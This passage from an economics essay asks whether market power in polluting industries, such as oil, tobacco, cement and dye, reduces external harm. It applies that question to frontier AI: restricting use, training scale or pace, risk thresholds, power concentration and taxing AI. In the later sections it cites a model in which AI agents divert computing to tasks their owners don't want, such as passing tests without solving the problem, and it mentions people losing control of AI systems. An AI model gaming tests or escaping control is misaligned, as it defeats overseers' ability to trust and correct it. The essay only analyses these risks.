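If $53 was typical of the whole period, the loss from lost trades was about $2.2 trillion after discounting. Adding the full $916 billion of production costs brings the total to $3.1 trillion. The avoided damage is $4.1 trillion at $250 a tonne and $3.1 trillion at $190, the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate. On these rough figures, the world gained at the higher value and broke even at the lower one. The actual loss from lost trades was probably smaller, because oil was unusually expensive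 in 1980. But some of the avoided emissions were only postponed, so the benefit was probably smaller too.

In *When OPEC Leads and the Fringe Follows*, Benchekroun, Elgersma and colleagues (2026) modelled the extraction of the world's remaining oil and found that the cartel makes the world worse off. In their model, OPEC has 1,238 billion barrels that cost $16 each to extract, and other producers have 480 billion that cost $39 each. All of this oil is eventually burned whatever the cartel does, so the cartel can benefit the climate only by delaying when it is burned. Benchekroun and colleagues valued the climate harm at $250 per tonne of carbon, which is only about $68 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

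| Oil market | Climate damage | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | $37.4 trillion | $123.6 trillion |
| Cartel and outsiders choose at the same time | $33.5 trillion | $118.2 trillion |
| Cartel moves first and can commit to a plan | $34.3 trillion | $121.1 trillion |
| Cartel moves first but can change its plan | $34.8 trillion | $120.2 trillion |
| Same total output as the row above, but cheapest oil first | $34.6 trillion | $124.6 trillion |
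| Best possible outcome | $35.0 trillion | $124.7 trillion |

When the cartel and outsiders choose at the same time, climate damage is $3.9 trillion lower than under competition, but total welfare is $5.4 trillion lower, so buyers and sellers together lose $9.3 trillion. Because nobody in these markets pays for carbon, a higher value for the harm would raise the estimated damage without changing anyone's output. Total welfare would be the same under the cartel and competition at a carbon value of about $160 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and about $5 trillion higher under the cartel at $250. Much of the disagreement between this study and the one by Asker and colleagues therefore comes from their different carbon values.

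The fifth row of the table keeps the cartel's total output in each year but uses the cheap OPEC oil first, which no market would do by itself. Welfare is then higher than under competition, even at $68 a tonne. In this model, restricting total output is beneficial, and the harm comes from pumping outsiders' expensive oil too early. A single owner of all the oil would have no reason to pump the expensive oil early.

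A smaller cartel may not help the climate. If only Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates restrict output, and all producers choose output at the same time, climate damage rises from $36.7 trillion to $36.8 trillion. Total welfare falls by $4.1 trillion, less than under the full cartel, and even the three members earn less than they would under competition. But if the three move first, their cheap oil is extracted before the outsiders' oil, and total welfare is $0.2 trillion higher than under competition.

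Adding a carbon tax does better than relying on the cartel alone. Benchekroun and colleagues found that when the full cartel moves first but can change its plan, a tax of about $150 per tonne of carbon raises welfare to 99.98 per cent of the maximum. The tax is well below the harm of $250 per tonne, as expected when a cartel already restricts output.

These totals exclude the extra money that buyers pay producers. In 1980, the world used roughly 23 billion barrels of oil and paid about $84 a barrel more than the simulated competitive price, or $1.9 trillion in total. Asker and colleagues leave this sum out because it is a transfer for the world as a whole, although it is a loss for a country that imports its oil. They say that they are not defending OPEC.

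### The breakup of American Tobacco

A breakup provides a different kind of evidence because it shows the same industry first with market power and then with more competition. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the breakup of the American Tobacco Company, which made most of the country's cigarettes. Several rivals took its place, including R. J. Reynolds and Liggett & Myers. If the trust had been holding back sales, its breakup should have led people to smoke more.

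Smoking increased after the breakup, with Americans buying 8.6 billion cigarettes in 1910, 17.9 billion in 1915 and 44.6 billion in 1920. But sales had also more than doubled from 3.6 billion in 1905 to the 1910 figure, while the trust was still intact. The national totals therefore show no clear jump in growth after the breakup, and the First World War makes the later figures harder to interpret. Isolating the breakup's effect would require comparing places or products that the trust had controlled to different degrees.

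Cigarette companies also competed through advertising. Reynolds launched Camel with a national campaign in 1913, and its rivals promoted their own brands. Companies advertise cigarettes mainly to win smokers from their rivals, but the advertisements can also persuade people to start smoking. Breaking up a monopoly may therefore increase demand for a harmful product as well as lower its price.

Most of the harm from cigarettes falls on the people who buy them, so apart from second-hand smoke it isn't external. A higher price can still affect welfare in a similar way. A smoker in 1911 who didn't know the risks bought more cigarettes than was good for him, and a higher price would have protected him from some of the damage. Unlike a laundry covered in soot, he could have protected himself if someone had told him the risks.

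### Carbon permits for cement

Cement plants often have few nearby competitors, so research on the industry examines the effects of adding a carbon price where firms already have market power. Asker and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Meredith Fowlie, Mar Reguant and Stephen Ryan that compared ways of giving out carbon permits in this industry. Some methods that ignored market power made society worse off than no regulation. Buchanan had warned that taxing a monopolist could have this effect.

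Giving plants free permits in proportion to their output is a better method, because it can preserve the incentive to pollute less without cutting output so much. Suppose making a tonne of cement releases 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a permit for one tonne costs $40. If the plant has to buy all its permits, each tonne of cement costs $36 more to make. If the government gives it 0.7 permits per tonne of cement, the extra cost is only $8. The plant still saves $40 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids, because it can sell the permit or buy one fewer. The free permits work as a subsidy to output, which offsets some of the effect of market power.

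They also reduce leakage, since a plant whose costs rise by $8 loses fewer customers to foreign producers who pay nothing for carbon. But in an industry with many competing plants and no imports, the same subsidy would be a mistake, because buyers would pay too little for a product that pollutes.

### Electricity and gas prices

Prices can also exceed cost without a cartel or unregulated monopoly. Regulators commonly let electricity and gas companies recover much of the cost of wires and pipes through the price of each unit, which raises that price above the cost of supplying one more unit, as happens under monopoly. Whether the price is too high for society depends on how much harm the pollution causes.

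Asker and colleagues cite two studies that compared regulated energy prices in the United States with the full cost of one more unit, including external harm. Lucas Davis and Erich Muehlegger studied natural gas in 2010, and Severin Borenstein and James Bushnell studied electricity in 2022. Both studies found that prices often exceeded this full cost. In those cases the markup is larger than the cost of the external harm, so people use too little energy.

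Whether electricity is priced above or below its full cost, including pollution, varies from place to place. Suppose that generating one more unit costs 4 cents and the company adds 6 cents for its wires, making the price 10 cents. If the power comes mostly from gas and pollution does 3 cents of harm per unit, the full cost is 7 cents and the price is too high. If it comes mostly from coal and pollution does 8 cents of harm, the full cost is 12 cents and the price is too low. A tax equal to the pollution harm would raise the price to 13 cents in the gas region, further above the full cost. In the coal region it would raise the price to 18 cents, which is 6 cents above the full cost instead of 2 cents below it.

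A constant price can equal the average full cost of power and still be wrong most of the time. If the full cost is 5 cents at night and 15 cents on a hot afternoon, a constant price of 10 cents discourages people from using cheap power at night and encourages them to use too much in the afternoon. Changing the average markup can't correct both errors. A company could instead charge a fixed monthly fee for the wires and set the price of each unit at its full cost for that hour.

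## The proposal for a second-best defence in antitrust law

OPEC's members are governments, to which competition law rarely applies. Private companies that agreed to sell less of a harmful product would have to defend the agreement in court, and in the United States they would probably lose before anyone had measured the harm. In 2000 Hammer proposed that American courts let such companies win if they can prove that their restraint offsets another failure in the same market.

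### How courts treat agreements to limit output

The Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest of the main American antitrust laws, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so the courts apply the Act only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the good effects against the bad. For a few kinds of agreement, they use the per se rule and skip the weighing. According to *Disapproval of Quick Look Approval* (2022), these include agreements between competitors to fix prices, reduce output or divide up customers.

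The per se rule can condemn an agreement that does more good than harm. Nachbar (2023) discusses a fashion guild with rules to protect its members' designs. Whether the rules made society richer or poorer depended on facts about the clothing and textile markets, but the Supreme Court struck them down without weighing those facts.

Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might not accept safety as a justification even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act.

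Much of modern antitrust thinking treats lower output as the harm itself. The judge and legal scholar Robert Bork wrote that the task of antitrust was to prohibit conduct "whose net effect is output restricting and hence detrimental". In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled five to four, in a case about American Express, that the government had to show a fall in output. If a product does severe external harm, lower output is the main benefit of a restriction, but such a test treats it as evidence against the restriction. Newman (2022), in *The Output-Welfare Fallacy*, argues that output is a poor guide to welfare, partly because firms can push costs onto other people. Newman cites one earlier critic of the focus on output, Daniel Crane, who argued in 2005 that antitrust should not blindly seek more output from industries like tobacco that do more harm than good.

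### Hammer's four requirements

Hammer would keep the presumption against agreements of this kind but let defendants rebut it, even where the per se rule now applies. They would have to prove four things:

1. The restraint responds to an identifiable market failure, such as external harm or badly informed buyers.
2. It produces a net gain in total welfare.
3. It will not substantially impair later efforts, public or private, to correct the failure.
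4. The defendants have no less restrictive way, consistent with antitrust law, to achieve a similar gain.

The first requirement excludes little by itself. In the 1960s American carmakers conspired to suppress research on pollution-control devices. One alleged reason was that a company could not recover the cost of a device that mainly benefited people other than the buyer. That is a real market failure, but the agreement would fail the second requirement because it made the failure worse.

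Defendants would have to prove all four points by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the usual one in civil cases. Hammer chose it so that courts' early mistakes would mostly be to reject good restraints, as they already do. He thought courts might relax the standard with experience.

He uses external harm as an illustration because it is easy to follow, but says it is not his strongest case or the most likely use of the defence. He considers hospitals a more plausible example. When insurers pay most bills without question, hospitals compete by providing private parking for physicians or buying equipment that a neighbouring hospital already has. Some of this spending costs more than it is worth to patients and only moves them from one hospital to another, so a merger that reduced it could raise total welfare.

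But the hospitals might fail the third requirement. Large employers and government health programmes can also control costs by making hospitals bid for their business, and hospital mergers make this harder. The hospitals would have to show that such bidding was unlikely to develop in their area.

Joint research ventures may fit the requirements best. Firms do too little research if they expect rivals to copy the results, and sharing the cost can correct this. But courts already judge such ventures under the rule of reason, so these firms have less need of a new defence.

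### Two polluters who merge

Hammer gives no figures for his example of two polluters who merge into a monopoly, but we can use figures from the dye market. Suppose the only two dye works on the river are Cournot competitors that want to merge, and each barrel does $40 of damage.

They could easily meet the first requirement, because the price of dye doesn't cover the damage. But to do so they would have to prove in public how harmful their own product is. Hammer expects that this would deter cigarette companies from using the defence, and that such disclosures would invite the government to act.

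Whether the merger meets the second requirement depends on the size of the damage. It would cut sales from 53.3 barrels to 40 and raise the price from $46.67 to $60.

| Effect of the merger on | Damage of $30 a barrel | Damage of $40 a barrel |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | −$622 | −$622 |
| Owners | +$178 | +$178 |
| People downstream | +$400 | +$533 |
| Total welfare | −$44 | +$89 |

The merger passes only if the damage is above about $33, so it passes at $40 and fails at $30. If credible estimates of the damage ran from $25 to $50, the works could hardly prove their case by clear and convincing evidence.

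The owners gain $178 at either level of damage, so they have as much reason to fight for a bad merger as for a good one. Hammer recognises that firms will spend too much on litigation when a restraint benefits them at buyers' expense, which is another reason for his strict standard of proof.

Under the third requirement, the court would ask whether the merger would make a later tax or rule harder to introduce. Hammer thinks a cigarette cartel would be unlikely to prevent future taxes. The dye market is more worrying. If the works can treat their waste on the terms described earlier, a full charge on damage would cost each of the two separate firms $486 of profit per period, and the merged firm $1,094. The merged firm would therefore have more than twice as much reason as either separate firm to pay for a campaign against the charge.

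Hemel (2017), in *Monopoly Power Political Power and the Market for Bads*, also asks whether concentration among producers of harmful goods would make a corrective tax less likely. Hammer would have judges consider whether a merger makes public remedies harder to introduce, but ignore how their own ruling might affect politics. A judge following this advice could still consider that the merged firm has more at stake, but would find it hard to predict how the firm would act as a result.

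The fourth requirement could defeat the merger. If the two works stayed separate and each spent $5 a barrel on treating its waste, total welfare would be $1,000, compared with $800 after the merger. Treatment is also less restrictive than the merger. Neither firm would choose to treat its waste, but Hammer asks what defendants *could* do, and read literally, that includes treatment. If the court considered only what they would do willingly, the requirement would exclude very little, because firms seldom volunteer for a remedy that costs them money.

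Hammer also suggests that, for cigarettes, a price-fixing agreement might be less restrictive than a merger, presumably because it is easier to undo. This would reverse the usual legal ranking, in which price fixing is illegal per se and mergers can be defended.

### Which buyers' losses count

The defence depends on the court counting total welfare. If the court counts only consumer surplus, measured from the competitive price, no amount of external harm can justify the merger, because buyers lose $622 and the court ignores everyone else's gains.

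If the court measures from a price that includes the damage, the merger passes when the damage is $40, because the merged firm would charge the full cost of $60. Hammer defends this starting point with the example of two companies that log a national forest without paying the full social cost. Their customers have been paying too little for timber, so he sees nothing unfair in a merger that raises the price.

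American courts often describe their goal as "consumer welfare", but writers use the phrase to mean different things. Bork counted the owners of firms as consumers, so he meant total welfare. Robert Lande, the leading advocate of the consumer surplus standard, argued that the antitrust laws exist mainly to stop sellers from taking wealth from buyers. The merging dye works would lose under Lande's standard.

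### Leslie's defence for price fixing

Christopher Leslie had proposed a narrower defence in a 1993 article, *Achieving Efficiency Through Collusion*. It would cover competitors who fix the price of a product that does substantial external harm. As Hammer summarises it, the product must also be taxed too little, have feasible alternatives and have elastic demand, meaning that buyers cut back sharply when the price rises.

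Leslie's conditions are easier to check than Hammer's because they concern the product rather than the effects of a particular agreement. But price fixing can do more harm than good even when a product meets all four. This would happen in the dye market with curved demand, where a 1 per cent price rise cuts sales by about 2 per cent, if dye were untaxed, buyers had a harmless substitute and each barrel did $5 of damage. A cartel of all the works would prevent $300 of damage by making 60 fewer barrels, but those barrels would have been worth $400 more than they cost to make, so total welfare would fall by $100.

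The conditions can also exclude a restriction that does some good. Oil would probably fail the requirement that demand be elastic, because buyers cut back so little when its price rises, yet oil is the product for which economists have measured the largest benefit from market power. When demand is this unresponsive, the price has to rise a lot to reduce harm, so buyers pay much more. That may be a good reason to reject a cartel, but it concerns fairness to buyers more than total welfare.

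Other scholars have proposed defences for restraints that correct market failures, though with different conditions. Joseph Brodley would have allowed a restraint only if competition could eventually return. Hammer rejects this condition because many market failures are permanent. If dye always pollutes the river, restoring competition after ten years would bring back the extra pollution.

Newman, in *Procompetitive Justifications in Antitrust Law*, also argues that courts should judge a restraint's claimed benefits by whether the restraint addresses a market failure. That would give defendants a clearer way to meet Hammer's first requirement, but a court would still have to decide whether harm to outsiders counts.

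### Whether judges can do the analysis

Several leading antitrust scholars thought courts should leave second-best problems alone. Bork held that judges could not do the economic analysis. Herbert Hovenkamp called the theory "extraordinarily complex" and impractical. Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner accepted that failures can interact within a single market as well as between markets, but still advised promoting competition one market at a time.

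Hammer replies that when two market failures occur in the same market, courts could use the tools they already use in ordinary cases. When two makers of similar sweets merge, for example, economists estimate how many customers who abandon one brand after a price rise would switch to the other. They use these estimates to predict prices after the merger, and can then easily estimate buyers' losses and sellers' gains. In a 1995 case about breakfast cereals, a federal court considered such evidence and found that few people who gave up Grape-Nuts would switch to Shredded Wheat.

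This answers only part of the objection. In the dye merger, such methods could estimate the $622 loss to buyers and the $178 gain to owners, but not the $533 gain to people downstream, which decides the case. Hammer points out that juries already put a money value on injuries when they award damages. But juries usually value harm that has already happened to particular people, whereas a court hearing this defence would have to predict harm to everyone affected.

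Courts could use an official estimate of the harm where one exists, such as the Environmental Protection Agency's figure of $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The defence would be easier to prove for harms that governments already know how to tax than for new or uncertain harms, for which a tax is also difficult to set.

A convincing argument can also be wrong, as Hammer shows with an example from health care. Martin Gaynor, Deborah Haas-Wilson and William Vogt found in 1998 that when insurers compete, higher prices from a hospital monopoly need not bring any gain by reducing the overuse of care. Insured patients use too much care because they pay little of the cost, but insurers already set patients' share of the bill to limit this. A judge who considered only the overuse might well approve a hospital merger for a benefit it may not bring.

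Hammer considers the defence worth having if the gains from good restraints that courts would newly allow exceed the legal costs plus the losses from bad restraints allowed by mistake. He admits that these amounts are hard to estimate. He thinks the uncertainty favours trying a cautious version, because real cases would show how well it works. But each mistaken approval would harm actual buyers, and a merger is hard to reverse.

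### Whether Congress has already decided

Bork also objected that Congress had chosen competition as national policy, so judges had no authority to prefer something else. Hammer replies that the statutes never define competition and that courts have always developed antitrust law case by case. In 1966 the Supreme Court blocked a merger between two grocery chains with a combined 7.5 per cent of the Los Angeles market. By the 1990s, lower courts would hear evidence that a merger would make firms more efficient, although Congress had not amended the merger law to allow this. Congress can overrule the courts if it dislikes the law they have developed.

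Hammer accepts that his defence would not survive a strict reading of the merger law, which Congress strengthened in 1950 to protect small businesses and prevent economic concentration. The engineers' case is also a serious obstacle, because the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous in a particular profession.

Congress has exempted some activities from antitrust law, including much of the insurance business and certain agreements between newspapers. Companies with a good case for restricting a harmful product could ask for a similar exemption. If Congress were willing to grant one, it could also tax or regulate the product, so a defence in court would matter most when Congress had done nothing.

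Hammer suggested that the best place to start might be with the officials who decide which restraints to challenge. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaborations between competitors, and Felstead reports that several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety work among AI companies. In June 2026 he considered it uncertain whether a court would accept a safety justification, though he thought judges might be more lenient if the risks were catastrophic and fell largely on outsiders. Favourable federal guidance would reduce the risk of a federal case, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

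## What would have to be restricted in frontier AI

Making less dye does less damage to the river, so a monopolist who restricts output unintentionally helps people downstream. The same argument applies to frontier AI only if a monopolist would produce less of something and thereby reduce external harm. The most serious possible harm is catastrophic risk. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, use the term for high-impact, irreversible damage, such as people losing control of AI systems or someone using AI to make biological weapons. They treat it as an external harm because developers gain from frontier AI while society and future generations bear the risk.

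An AI company's "output" could mean how much people use its released models, how much computing power it puts into training new ones, or how quickly its models become more capable. A monopolist might choose less of one and more of another.

### Use of released models

AI use is the nearest equivalent to barrels of dye. Companies sell subscriptions or charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. A monopolist would charge more and people would use AI less, which would reduce any harm that grows with use. Faivre and Cen give electricity demand as an example of such a harm.

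Catastrophic misuse may need only one user, just as the waste from the first barrel kills all the fish in the lake example. If a subscription goes from $20 to $40 a month, many students and hobbyists will cancel, but a group planning to make a biological weapon will probably pay. Checking who the customers are would reduce this risk more than charging all of them a higher price. Loss of control may not depend on sales at all, because developers also run their most capable models inside the company, sometimes before any customer has access.

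A higher price could even speed up research, because customers and researchers use the same chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, schedules training around customers' busiest hours. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on computing for customers. If a price rise had halved customers' use and Anthropic had moved the spare chips to research, its research computing would have grown by about a third.

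The company might instead have bought fewer chips, since lower sales also give it less reason to expand. But a monopolist's profits are higher, so a lack of money would not limit its research. We can therefore infer little about research from a fall in use.

### The scale of training

Larger training runs have been one of the main sources of more capable models, so a monopolist that trained less might reduce the risk. But competing developers duplicate much of one another's work, and a monopolist could save money by ending that duplication without making its best model any smaller.

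Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion on training a model. A company that bought all five could train a single $30 billion model instead. Total spending on training would fall by 40 per cent, but the largest model would cost three times as much. The merger might make the world safer if each model is a separate chance for something to go wrong, but it would probably make the world less safe if the danger comes from the most capable model.

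The merged company would have a good reason to spend more on its one model, because it could spread the cost over the customers of all the companies that merged. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, finds moderate support for a similar effect in manufacturing, where a new process that saves a dollar a unit is worth more to a firm that makes more units.

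A limit on the training of released models would also leave most research untouched. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The share was about 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Halving the final runs would have cut OpenAI's research computing by only about 5 per cent.

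Even a cut in all AI computing could backfire. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents may divert some of it from useful work to a task their owners don't want, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. A loss that hits every firm becomes more likely as the total diverted capacity grows. Investors account for this possible loss when they value capacity, but each treats its probability as fixed. In an economy with one industry, Pinter finds conditions under which firms install too much capacity and a small coordinated cut makes people better off.

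With two industries, the result can reverse. In Pinter's example, one industry makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers want both together. More AI capacity in the device industry increases the supply of devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The software firms' agents are partly rewarded for profit, so they switch capacity back to useful work, and total diversion falls. Restricting AI capacity in the device industry would then make the common loss more likely.

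### The pace of progress

A slower pace would give researchers and governments more time to find problems in one generation of models before the next arrives. Of the three kinds of output, pace therefore has the most plausible link to catastrophic risk, but it is less clear that a monopolist would choose to go slowly.

Suppose a monopolist earns $60 billion a year from its current model. A much better model would earn $100 billion a year but make the current one obsolete, so the monopolist would gain only $40 billion a year by developing it. A newcomer with no existing product would gain the full $100 billion. If development costs the equivalent of $50 billion a year, only the newcomer would develop the better model. Kenneth Arrow described this difference in 1962, and economists now call it the replacement effect.

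Arrow assumed that nobody else could develop the new technology. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that when a rival might, a monopolist can be willing to spend more than the rival to develop it first. Suppose a rival that develops the better model first earns $50 billion a year, while the original company's profit falls from $60 billion to $20 billion because its old model still attracts some customers. The rival would spend up to $50 billion a year to win. The original company would spend up to $80 billion, the difference between the $100 billion it would earn if it won and the $20 billion if it lost. Without the threat of a rival, the better model would be worth only $40 billion a year to the original company.

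This motive is weaker if research is unpredictable and the new model would make the old one obsolete. Jennifer Reinganum found in 1983 that the established company then invests less than its challenger, because succeeding would end its existing profits sooner. A company with a large lead may also be able to slow down, because in some of the models that Gilbert surveys, rivals compete hardest when they are level and give up when one is far ahead.

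Two features of AI weaken the replacement effect further. Arrow was writing about cheaper ways to make the same product, whereas AI companies often sell a new model alongside older or smaller ones and charge different customers different prices. A new product sold this way can be worth more to a monopolist than to a newcomer. *Product Innovation Incentives* uses an economic model where the new product doesn't fully replace the old one, and finds that monopoly gives a stronger incentive to innovate than a two-firm market if and only if the new product is of higher quality. New frontier models are usually of higher quality than the older ones.

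Arrow also assumed that the inventor could prevent copying. Where firms can't prevent it, Gilbert finds that competition generally reduces the incentive to innovate, because rivals share the gains. AI companies learn from one another. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. A monopolist with no rivals to copy it would keep more of the value of each advance, and so might invest more.

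Evidence from other industries still gives some support to the view that monopoly slows progress. Gilbert finds little sign that concentrated markets promote new products and some evidence that competition does. But a monopoly has to be secure to have this effect, and today's leading AI companies are not secure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Merging the current leaders would not remove the fear of losing if others could still catch up.

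### How much risk a restriction must remove

Suppose that a monopoly or cartel does slow frontier AI, and that the AI services people go without would have been worth $50 billion a year more than they cost to provide. Suppose also that a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, somewhat less than the world's output in a year. The restriction is worthwhile if

Reduction in annual risk > surplus lost per year / damage from a catastrophe

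With these figures, it has to cut the annual probability of a catastrophe by more than 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000. Both figures are illustrative, and this threshold changes in proportion to each.

| Surplus lost per year | Catastrophe of $10 trillion | Catastrophe of $100 trillion | Catastrophe of $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1 points | 0.01 points | 0.001 points |
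| $50 billion | 0.5 points | 0.05 points | 0.005 points |
| $500 billion | 5 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |

Whether a cut of 0.05 percentage points is realistic depends on the size of the initial risk. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the restriction has to remove a twentieth of it, and if it is 0.1 per cent, half. If it is 0.01 per cent, no restriction could be worth $50 billion a year, because even removing the risk entirely would save only $10 billion.

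Human extinction would be far worse than a $100 trillion loss. Valuing each of 8 billion lives at $1 million gives $8,000 trillion, so the restriction would need to cut the annual risk by only about one chance in 160,000 to make up for the lost surplus. The same valuation also magnifies mistakes. A restriction that raised the annual risk by 0.001 percentage points, perhaps by putting more computing power into one enormous model, would do $80 billion of expected damage a year. At this valuation, the lost surplus matters far less than whether the restriction lowers the risk at all.

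The $50 billion is also a net figure. If the demand curve is a straight line and a monopoly replaces full competition, buyers lose $150 billion and the monopolist gains $100 billion. Someone who gives the monopolist's profit no weight would require a cut in risk three times as large, 0.15 points.

### Benefits that developers don't capture

Unlike dye works, which only harm outsiders, AI developers also create benefits that they can't charge for, because other people build on their discoveries and competition passes much of the value on to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy captured only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If AI is similar, competing developers may already do too little research, and a monopolist who slowed it further would make that worse.

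For example, a developer will fund a $1 billion project if it expects to earn at least that much. If $1 billion is 2 per cent of the project's value to society, society gains $49 billion after costs. The project then does more harm than good only if it adds more than 0.049 percentage points to the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe.

But that probably overstates the benefit of one more frontier model. Nordhaus's figure is an average for all kinds of innovation, and several developers are working on similar models. Suppose a model would give people $50 billion of benefits over ten years, but a rival would release an equally good one two months later. The first developer's work brings society only two months of extra benefits, or about $800 million, which is less than the project cost. The developer may still profit by taking customers from its rival. So developers could be doing too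 much research of this kind, even without counting the risk.

### Risk that is only postponed

Slower development might only delay a catastrophe, just as a cartel might only delay the burning of oil. Suppose the danger comes entirely when developers first build systems above some level of capability, and that this step has a 5 per cent chance of causing the $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $5 trillion whether they take the step next year or the year after. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a year's delay would be worth about $240 billion. But the delay would also postpone the systems' benefits, and many people would deny that a catastrophe is less bad because it happens later.

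Delay does lasting good if people use the time to make the step safer. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent would be worth $100 billion, the cost of two years of restriction at $50 billion a year. A monopolist who goes slowly gives safety researchers that time but has no more reason than before to pay for precautions that customers don't value.

The danger might instead last as long as such systems exist. If they bring a 0.1 per cent risk every year, delaying them by a year avoids $100 billion of expected damage, even if nobody learns anything during the delay. That gain disappears if the dangerous period has a fixed length and so also ends a year later.

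A limit on spending would also weaken over time. Axios reports that the cost of computing is falling rapidly as chips and software become more efficient. If that cost halved every year, a developer that kept its training budget at $1 billion could, after three years, train a model that would have cost $8 billion at the start. A cartel would therefore have to keep lowering the limit to hold the scale of training constant. If the cartel later broke up, its members could use the cheaper chips to expand quickly, leaving little time to study models of intermediate scale.

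### One company in control

Market power in the dye market is a separate problem from pollution, but in frontier AI, market power may itself harm outsiders. If one company controlled the only systems able to do much of the world's scientific research, cyber defence or military planning, its owners would gain power over people who have never bought anything from it. They could refuse to supply a government they disliked, or help a small group seize power. This harm becomes more likely as the number of developers falls.

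Suppose a monopoly cuts the annual risk of a catastrophic accident by 0.06 percentage points but raises the annual risk that someone uses its AI to take lasting control of society by 0.02 points. If either outcome would do $100 trillion of damage, the net reduction in risk is worth $40 billion a year. That isn't enough to justify losing $50 billion of surplus a year, although the reduction in accident risk alone, worth $60 billion, would have been.

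Much depends on who runs the company. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. With the employees' support, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares in the company's governance. Customers and governments that object to Anthropic's decisions can go elsewhere while it has strong competitors, but they could not if it were the only developer. A cartel that limited only the pace of research would concentrate power less than a merger, because its members would still own their models separately.

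### What developers stand to lose

AI developers would suffer in a global catastrophe themselves, unlike dye works owners who live upstream of their own pollution, so they already bear part of the harm. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would lose all its value in a $100 trillion catastrophe. Reducing the probability by 0.05 percentage points would cut expected losses by $500 million for its owners and $50 billion for the world. The owners therefore have some reason to take care, but only a hundredth as much as they should.

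The same precaution would save a single owner of five such companies $2.5 billion. This is an argument for concentration, like the one for a single owner of dye works that pollute one another's water, but 95 per cent of the harm would still fall on other people. Concentration might not help if the owner handed control to an AI system. Pinter considers one system that manages the computing capacity of many firms. Diverting capacity exposes those firms to more risk but also lowers their wage bills, and the system takes both effects into account, so putting more firms under its control can either increase or reduce diversion.

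The leaders of AI developers could lose more than money, since they and their families might die too. That should make them cautious if stopping would keep them safe. But if a leader expects a rival to build the same system anyway, stopping unilaterally gives up the profit and removes little of the danger. This may help explain why, in Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic is unwilling to slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

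### Taxing AI

The direct remedy is to charge developers for the risk. Faivre and Cen describe several recent American proposals to tax AI, but most have other aims. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies that would start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund, financed by technology companies, for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' use of electricity, which gives companies a reason to use less power. A one-time tax does little to change a company's later behaviour, because nothing the company does afterwards affects what it owes.

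To reduce catastrophic risk, a tax would have to fall on something that tracks the risk and that developers can change. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing use when harm grows with use, and taxing an earlier stage, such as training, when the harm arises there and nobody can undo it. But the computing used in a training run is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. Faivre and Cen also warn that taxing every kind of training could discourage businesses from adapting existing models in useful ways.

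Setting the tax rate is harder still. If a training run adds 0.001 percentage points to the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe, the charge should be $1 billion, leaving aside any benefits to outsiders. If the true figure is ten times higher or lower, the charge should be $10 billion or $100 million. Faivre and Cen call such estimates inherently speculative. But defending a monopoly because it reduces risk requires much the same estimates, and a tax can be lower for developers who take better precautions. A tax also collects the money before any catastrophe, after which there might be no company left to sue.

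In Pinter's two-industry example, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other. Pinter also finds that spending more on checking AI agents' actions does not necessarily help on its own, because when every firm checks more, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable. But a small coordinated shift of spending from new capacity to checking can make people better off.

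Developers might move their computing abroad to avoid a tax, which resembles the leakage that weakens a cartel. They would also lobby against the tax. But Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, whereas most other AI laws would need broader support in the Senate.

The tax revenue could also pay for oversight, even at a rate far too low to change what developers do. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress provided up to $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A tax of about 0.1 per cent on that spending would have matched the centre's funding for the year.

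## What economic models say about having fewer AI developers

In Buchanan's argument, a monopoly reduces harm by selling less. Recent models of AI development describe another way fewer firms could reduce harm. They are about how a developer divides its resources between getting ahead and staying safe, and the price customers pay matters little in them.

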